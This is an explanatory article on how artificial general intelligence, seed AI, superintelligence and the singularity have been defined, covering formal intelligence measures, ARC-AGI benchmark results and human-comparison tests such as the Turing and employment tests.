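# Artificial general intelligence and self-improving AI: the definitions and the record of early predictions

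## Narrow AI, general intelligence, seed AI and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with the breadth of human cognitive ability, one that can learn, reason and solve problems across the range of subjects that people can. The less familiar term seed AI means a program that starts out below human level, understands its own design, and rewrites that design to become more capable. It mostly describes how a system gains its abilities, whereas AGI describes the abilities themselves. Researchers and futurists have predicted machines of both kinds since the middle of the twentieth century, often without saying which they meant. The two are easy to confuse because many of the people who wanted AGI expected to reach it through seed AI.

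### Narrow and general systems

A chess program is the standard example of narrow AI, meaning a system that performs well in one domain and cannot transfer its ability to others. A classical chess program lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each move, and so on, building a tree of possible games. In noughts and crosses, where the first two moves can be played in only 72 ways, the tree is small enough to search to the end. The chess tree is far too large, so the program stops at some depth and scores each position with a formula that, for example, adds points for a queen and subtracts points for an exposed king. It then works backwards to find the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies.

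Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips. Its abilities were specific to chess and would not help anyone diagnose a patient or write a letter. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) recalls the search for a better vocabulary and gives Deep Blue as a reason to avoid the phrase "weak AI". He points out that Deep Blue is a rather good chess player and that the label needlessly insults its builders.

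People once saw chess as more than a narrow task. *What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, collects some examples. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. Newell's group cautioned that there might be some trick, related to thought as the wheel is to the leg, that played excellent chess and explained nothing about human thinking. They saw no such trick in sight, but deep search on fast hardware turned out to be more or less that. The post describes a similar shortcut in self-driving cars. Google got a long way by mapping almost every road in advance, which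 a researcher in the 1960s might not have thought of.

Adding more skills does not obviously make a system general either. The same post describes a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs in one system, superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The post acknowledges that this also describes most people. The difference is supposed to appear when a new kind of problem comes up. A person can often solve it, partly by applying what they learned elsewhere, while the bundle may have no program for it. Definitions disagree on how much of this transfer a system needs to count as general, and proposed tests range from making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen to doing ordinary paid jobs. Goertzel grants that no real system will ever be totally general, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

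### Seed AI

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a program "initially dumber than human" that can redesign itself to increase its intelligence, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. The wish for self-improving software is much older than the name, and Yampolskiy (2015) calls it a dream of computer scientists since the field began.

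Recursive self-improvement requires each improvement to make the system better at producing the next. A program that changes its own code to run a tenth faster has improved itself, but if speed wasn't limiting its search for further changes, the next improvement is no easier to find, and the process may well stop there. A seed AI that improved itself for a while and then got stuck would still have been a seed AI, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the process would run away, as Good argued in 1965 that it would.

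### Why one target does not imply another

A general intelligence need not be able to improve itself in this way, and people are the obvious example. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, separates "weak" from "strong" self-improvement. The growth of human culture is weak self-improvement, because an already powerful brain accumulates knowledge, which makes new knowledge easier to get, but the brain itself is not redesigned. Strong self-improvement would mean that the thing doing the improving also gets better. An AGI could be like people, able to learn almost anything but unable to make a better version of its own learning machinery.

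J. S. Hall makes the same point as a matter of logic. If humans can, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could then build another equal to itself. It does not follow that either the humans or the AI could keep building better minds without limit.

AGI could plausibly lead to self-improving AI. A machine at human level could be copied without twenty years of schooling, would not get tired, and would have direct access to fast calculation and large databases. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, concluded in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, and that such machines could work as engineers on their own improvement. This seems right, but AGI and self-improving AI are still different things, so a forecaster who predicts one has not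 necessarily predicted the other.

A seed AI may begin far below human level. How far below is less clear, and Yudkowsky's own writings differ. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) includes a table of assumptions for safety planning, one of which is that self-modifying systems "without general intelligence" could set off an open-ended growth in complexity. This is a cautious planning assumption and should not be read as a prediction. A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) expected a successful project to grow from a primitive general intelligence into a complex one, beginning perhaps with a "complete but imbecilic mind". Such a seed would have general intelligence from the start, but would be very bad at everything.

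Whether a seed AI is a type of AGI depends on whether "general" refers to the kind of system or to the level of ability it has reached. The two meanings are easily confused. *Seed AI*, an article on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a seed AI as an AGI that rewrites its own source code, then adds that it would probably start with minimal intelligence. These statements contradict each other if AGI means human-level ability.

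A system skilled mainly at programming fits neither target, but it might speed up AI research a good deal without being general. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in *The Plan to Singularity*, which calls source code the natural domain of AI. He expected a program with specialised intelligence about code to be an enormous help to human programmers. This is now called AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through software from loops that run through chip technology and chip production. It allows that the software loop alone might be enough to produce rapid and accelerating progress. That loop does not obviously require a system that can do unrelated work, such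 as driving a car or running a clinic.

Such a system would not have to be a seed AI in the original sense either. It might write the code that trains its successor without changing its own, while people choose the experiments and decide which results to keep. How far a specialized system could take this is an empirical question, since research also involves picking problems and judging results, which may require broader ability than writing code. But a forecast of "AI that accelerates AI" could come true before anyone builds AGI or a seed AI.

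### Superintelligence and the singularity

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but nowhere near superintelligent, because it exceeded people at nothing else. The term doesn't specify how such a system comes about. A seed AI might reach superintelligence by rewriting itself, or human engineers might get there by building one better system after another.

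Several early writers doubted that AGI would last as a middle stage between narrow AI and the singularity. Gubrud thought AI systems would probably develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* includes "near-human AI", which may have some abilities above the human level and some below it. Yudkowsky comments there that if self-improvement were very fast, such systems would exist only briefly, if at all.

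"Singularity" is the most overloaded word of the lot. Yudkowsky (2007) sorts its uses into three schools:

- **Unpredictability.** For Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who introduced the term, the singularity is the point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable from here.
- **Accelerating change.** For the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others, technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, in the strong version along curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
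- **Intelligence explosion.** For Good, and for Yudkowsky himself, minds that can design better minds close a loop, and growth runs away.

The three senses of "the singularity" support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky argues that their strong forms conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the intelligence explosion will not bend the curve and that the future beyond that point can be predicted. It is therefore worth asking which sense a forecast of "the singularity" uses. Vinge's sense is the original one, and keeping the word for it leaves "intelligence explosion" for Good's.

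### Where the words came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" originated in a paper on arms races that Gubrud wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud defined it as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason from it, and stand in for people "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition sound more psychological than it was, since Gubrud was concerned with replacing people at work and in war.

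The term spread from a book on powerful, broadly capable AI that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Its provisional title was *Real AI*, which Goertzel thought too controversial. The philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, one of whom is Legg, date this to 2001; Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". The manuscript of Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter for the book combines the old and new names, giving the title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

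In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) define AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown when it was created. They contrast it with narrow programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars. They deliberately left human level out of the definition because they thought "human-level intelligence" too hard to define for systems built quite unlike people. A flexible learner that was worse than people at most jobs could therefore meet their definition but not Gubrud's, while a system that could staff a factory with almost no self-understanding might meet only Gubrud's.

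Someone may have used the phrase *artificial general intelligence* before Gubrud and Legg. Merriam-Webster dates its earliest known use to 1989. Dictionary.com dates it to 2005–10, but the phrase appears earlier than that in Gubrud's paper.

The term "seed AI" dates from at least 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, listed a section called "Seed AIs". It is usually dated to around 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, offered a design for a "self-improving or 'seed' AI". In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. By 2001, the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* instead defined it as an AI "designed for" self-understanding and self-improvement. The later definition is easier to satisfy, because it includes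 a program that was designed to understand and improve itself but never does.

### Date, target and route

A forecast about AI usually makes claims about what will exist (the target), by when (the date) and by what means (the route). Any of these can be wrong while the others are right, and a forecast that omits one should get neither credit nor blame for it. The target needs to be settled first. Nobody can score "machine intelligence by 2000" without knowing whether the forecaster meant a chess champion, a factory manager or a program that rewrites itself, and it is unfair to choose the reading after seeing what happened.

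An engineer in 1970 might have predicted that by 1980 a computer would beat the world chess champion by applying rules of strategy that grandmasters had explained to its programmers. The engineer would have been right that a computer would win, but wrong about the date by seventeen years and wrong about the method, because Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. If the engineer had also argued that a machine with a grandmaster's understanding would soon be able to manage a company, Deep Blue's victory would not have supported that claim, because Deep Blue had no such understanding.

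## Defining general intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt

One way to define general intelligence is by how well a system handles tasks its builders did not prepare it for. Such definitions do not strictly need a comparison with people, although tests based on them tend to include one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

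### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a fly and a chatbot. They reduced a collection of informal definitions to one idea, the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set, and the symbols have these meanings:

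- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The set includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
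- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give a coin game as an example of an environment. The agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. A better learner would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward because the usual way to keep the sum of endless rewards finite is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

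The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all receive equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

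A toy case with three environments and invented program lengths shows how much the weights matter:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Card game | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25, and the generalist scores slightly less, 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.22. A plain average would have put the generalist ahead, 0.5 to 0.33. If the specialist had mastered the card game instead of the button, it would have scored only 0.06. The full measure penalizes specialists more than this example does, because it includes infinitely many other environments in which they can fail. Chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Since Deep Blue would score almost nothing in other environments, its universal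 intelligence would be tiny.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To know that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the value without ever reaching it. One practical substitute is to feed random bits to the reference machine and test the agent on the resulting environments. A given program of n bits appears with probability 2^(−n), so simple environments appear more often, roughly as the formula requires.

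The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. It is like choosing a programming language, since a built-in command for the card game shortens the program needed to describe it. If the card game takes 2 bits on another machine and the button takes 4, the score of the specialist in the table drops to 0.06 while the generalist's stays at 0.22, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

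The standard defence is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so an object's complexity differs between two machines by at most that length. The difference is relatively small for very complex objects, but the simplest environments dominate Υ, and for them the translator may be longer than the program itself. One can even design a machine that runs the specialist's favourite game whenever the first bit is 0 and otherwise treats the remaining bits as a program for an ordinary machine. That game then has a weight of one half. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective" in this sense. Defenders can still insist on a simple machine that isn't designed to favour particular environments, which seems reasonable but requires a judgement about which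 machines are simple.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's defence of it rests partly on an example in which a questioner offers you twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time. Each "yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when a "yes" gets you shot. An unintelligent player who says "no" in that round survives by luck, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer. A good test should therefore reward sensible guesses on average, and the sensible guess is that patterns are simple. This explains why an agent should expect simplicity when it knows nothing else, but it is a weaker reason to think that performance in the simplest environments matters most, since short programs don't describe real environments such as shops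 and hospitals.

The formula also does not measure how an agent acquired its abilities. A gigantic table of prepared responses would get the same score as a fast learner that behaved identically.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made that omission the centre of a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, on this account, because developers can buy skill with training data or with knowledge that they build in. Suppose two players reach the same chess rating, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Stripped of its weights and averages, his formula is a ratio:

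difficulty of generalisation ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The numerator is large when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has already encountered. Chollet defines all of these quantities using measures related to Kolmogorov complexity, so the exact value, like that of Legg and Hutter's measure, cannot be computed.

François Chollet's practical proxy for the ability to learn is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. In one of its puzzles, green lines on a black grid form closed loops in a few places. In the solved examples, the areas inside the loops turn yellow and everything else stays the same. The solver must then produce the correct output for a new grid, cell by cell. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw only on ideas that nearly everyone learns in childhood, such as objects, counting and inside versus outside. This restriction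 is meant to keep built-in knowledge roughly equal among solvers, so that differences in score reflect learning.

Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, at an initially reported cost of about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues had found that people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

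ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of simple grid operations, and that often combine several rules. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, people without training could solve all of them, though a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. The best competition entry of 2025 reached 24% on the hidden test set, at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later, four teams passed the 85% target, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

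*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the strongest systems works. Several copies of a language model separately write and test programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. A further step inspects and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running on four modest graphics processors with no internet access.

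ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The earlier versions give the solver all its information at the start. In the new one, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal, and has to work out the game by playing it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions used on each level with the number needed by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means matching or beating that human baseline on every level of every game. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers, because each extra action is experience that a more efficient learner would not have needed.

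The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Then it rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September that differ mainly in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what the model keeps between moves. In the standard harness the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra and Faisal's December figures for newer models show how much this matters:

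| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 in total, far more than the puzzle competition's budgets. More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper. The medium-effort run scored 38.6% and cost $48,000 because the model took more actions to get through the games.

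The adapter seems the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing models with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made much the same point about the earlier GPT-5.6. Some other harnesses do more than supply memory. The one built by Zeng and colleagues has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. It raised scores on the public games to about 99% in July, when the best verified score on hidden games was still below 8%. In Chollet's terms, some of that gain comes from built-in knowledge, because people who had thought about such games supplied the strategy. GPT-6 Astra later came up with a similar strategy by itself. ARC Prize observed it reducing unfamiliar games to logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking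 and planning.

### What the rising scores show

The hidden test sets rule out simple recall, so these systems do work out rules they have not seen before. It is much less clear how efficiently they acquired this ability, because the scores leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's ratio. The cost per puzzle covers computing at the time of the test, but not the text, code and practice puzzles used to train the model. A developer who trains a model on a million artificial ARC puzzles has raised its skill by adding experience, as Chollet described. *ARC Prize 2025* raises this worry, arguing that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their training had covered.

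Much lower scores can be more interesting from this point of view. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the roughly one thousand puzzles in the benchmark (with the test answers hidden). By Chollet's ratio, that 44% might count for more than a score twice as high from a model trained on much of the internet. The result is narrow, though, since the network can only do ARC puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Their program needs very little experience, but it starts with hand-written pattern detectors, which also count in the denominator of Chollet's ratio.

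ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which directly measures efficient learning within an unfamiliar task. Frieder scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a system that learns during a game only through its working context and its own files of confirmed and rejected rules. No one trained the model's weights on the test games. It is hard to call this anything but acquiring a skill. How much prior experience made it possible remains unmeasured, and human players also bring a lifetime of experience.

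ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and treats its benchmarks as measures of the remaining gap. It has replaced each version as AI systems caught up, and Faisal reports that a fourth, about inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. The definition allows for an end point, when nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than AI systems, although a critic could fairly complain that no score will ever be enough. A few dozen small games cannot show that AI systems match people at learning "any skill", so near-perfect scores on them are best read as removing one specific reason to say that AI systems fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and found that definitions based on skill acquisition did not support the claim that AGI had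 arrived. That assessment cites a 24% score on ARC-AGI-2, which AI systems have since surpassed.

### Generality and the choice of tasks

Legg and Hutter's measure depends on a weighting of environments, and ARC Prize's depends on the range of skills that people can learn. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) generalises from this sort of dependence, arguing that a system can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. Majumdar regards a claim that a system is AGI as undefined, rather than false, if it does not specify these.

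Part of the motivation comes from the "no free lunch" theorems. Every learning algorithm does equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems, because whatever helps on some problems hurts on others. A learner can do well only if the problems it meets have some structure that suits it. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one proposal about what that structure is.

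Majumdar then lists nine conditions for AGI, including adaptation within a task, transfer between tasks, and robustness. The most basic, breadth, requires the agent to reach a pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. He derives several impossibility results from these conditions, though they are weaker than they appear.

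According to the main theorem, the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. By that standard, Deep Blue has breadth in a world where chess is the only task. The proof shows that the framework permits absurdly narrow distributions, but not that a system's generality would change between two broad and reasonable ones.

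A second theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's AGI status, but this is true only of an agent already at the limit of tolerated failure. The proof mixes in a task that the agent fails, and it works only if the added share exceeds δ. If an agent fails 1% of tasks and the tolerated rate is 5%, it still meets the breadth requirement after any change that moves less than four percentage points of probability.

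Majumdar also proves that an agent's worst average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, and concludes that no distribution-independent notion of AGI exists. But an agent that passes every task in the family passes under every distribution, so the theorem describes such a notion. He has a good reason not to adopt this very demanding notion, since adding a single perverse task to the family would disqualify every agent. The proof of his theorem against universal robustness contains a plain error, because its last step holds only when the tolerated failure rate is exactly zero.

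Majumdar claims that no computer program, including an AGI itself, could certify AGI, and that self-improvement schemes which rely on such certification are therefore "ill-posed". Majumdar bases this on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem depends on allowing programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's agents have fixed limits on time and computing. Their performance on any finite list of tasks with a time limit is therefore decidable in principle by running them, though this might take an impractical amount of computation. A self-improving program could also test its successors on samples of tasks without requiring certainty, and Majumdar accepts that agents can improve empirically in this way.

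A claim about general intelligence must still specify the tasks, how they are scored, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar takes this requirement to show that AGI timelines are "category errors". That is right about a date for "AGI" with no further definition, but a forecast that machines will do the industrial and military jobs in Gubrud's definition by a certain year is clear enough to check. People might still disagree about the exact mix of jobs, but this would affect the verdict only for a system close to the pass mark.

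## Defining general intelligence by comparison with people

Most definitions of AGI compare the machine with people instead of defining intelligence mathematically. "As good as a human" could mean as good as a typical adult, a graduate, an expert in the subject or the best person alive. The tasks might be conversation, paid work or psychologists' puzzles. The definition also depends on how much help the machine may have and whether it must match people at most of the tasks or all of them. Aguilera Briones argues that these implicit choices largely determine whether a machine counts as AGI, and the best-known definitions make them very differently.

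### Conversation and jobs

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if judges cannot reliably tell. The judge may ask about anything, so the game covers more than a fixed list of questions would. But the machine has to imitate a person, which means hiding any ability that people lack. For this reason, Turing expected a well-prepared machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

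The difficulty of the game depends heavily on the conditions. MIRI uses the $100,000 Loebner Prize version, in which a program must fool half the judges during 30 minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and pictures. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used five-minute typed conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time.

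Two later tests require a body or something close to it. In the coffee test, a robot enters an unfamiliar American house and makes coffee. It must find the machine and the coffee and work out what the buttons do. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, thought jobs were a better measure than conversation. A system passes his employment test if it could completely automate economically important jobs. Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and later only to be able to do them. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggests listing jobs, with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence.

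No single person could pass all of those exams, so the employment test compares a machine with a whole workforce. MIRI admits that this is a bit unfair, but argues that a real AGI could train itself for each job much faster than a person could. Even if so, the test is much harder to pass than "as capable as a human", and the result still depends on which jobs are included.

### Surveys and "economically valuable work"

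High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term surveys use for machines that can do human work as well as people. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues ask when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could carry out 60% of professions as well as a typical human would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

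Even specialists confuse these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the Grace version as covering every task, but elsewhere uses Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe the Grace results.

The Grace surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two questions should get similar answers, but the median dates in the 2023 survey were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation question as one about economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain some of the gap, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Many respondents seem to have simply reacted to the wording.

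OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that this does not require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thought. It does require autonomy and better performance than people, whereas the otherwise similar definition from Sarma and colleagues requires only performance "at or above human level". A system that did most of an accountant's work but needed an accountant to direct each step could count as AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

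The Charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Counting by hours worked, by wages or by number of occupations would give different answers, especially for a system that can do office work but cannot lift anything. The Charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialised programs might qualify even if none of them was general.

### Levels, scores and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. It rates performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

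| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general form. Deep Blue is a narrow Virtuoso. A system qualifies for the general form if it reaches the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, though it may be much better or worse on the rest. Autonomy has a separate scale. According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" is the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of the time one level lower, at Emerging.

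The levels came without a set of tests. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one by borrowing from the exams psychologists give to people. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test results tend to go together. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 points, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

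| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The tasks for long-term memory storage include remembering the gist of a story after a delay and sticking to a user's correction later without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero in this domain, and none of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from speed or the two long-term memory domains.

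The total weights every domain equally, so a system with no lasting memory could score 90%, and the last ten points may be harder to gain than the first ten. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Neither method is obviously right, since a person who cannot form new memories still has most of their intelligence but would struggle to keep a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they are not predicting automation. They leave out motor skills and specialised professional know-how, and they do not require the combined expertise of all educated people.

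In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, replaced the single score with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. "Generation" includes movement as well as speech and text, so controlling a body counts here, unlike in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Speed is not a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it.

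Under their protocol, testers should keep the tasks private, so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both tasks and results. People take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. They are a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

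Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that amounts to AGI, but they describe one in which a system beats the median person in all ten faculties and "is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts". Most people would fall short of that profile. By definition, half the sample is below the median in any one faculty, and if the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it in all of them (½¹⁰ = 1/1024). Mental abilities do correlate, so the true share is larger.

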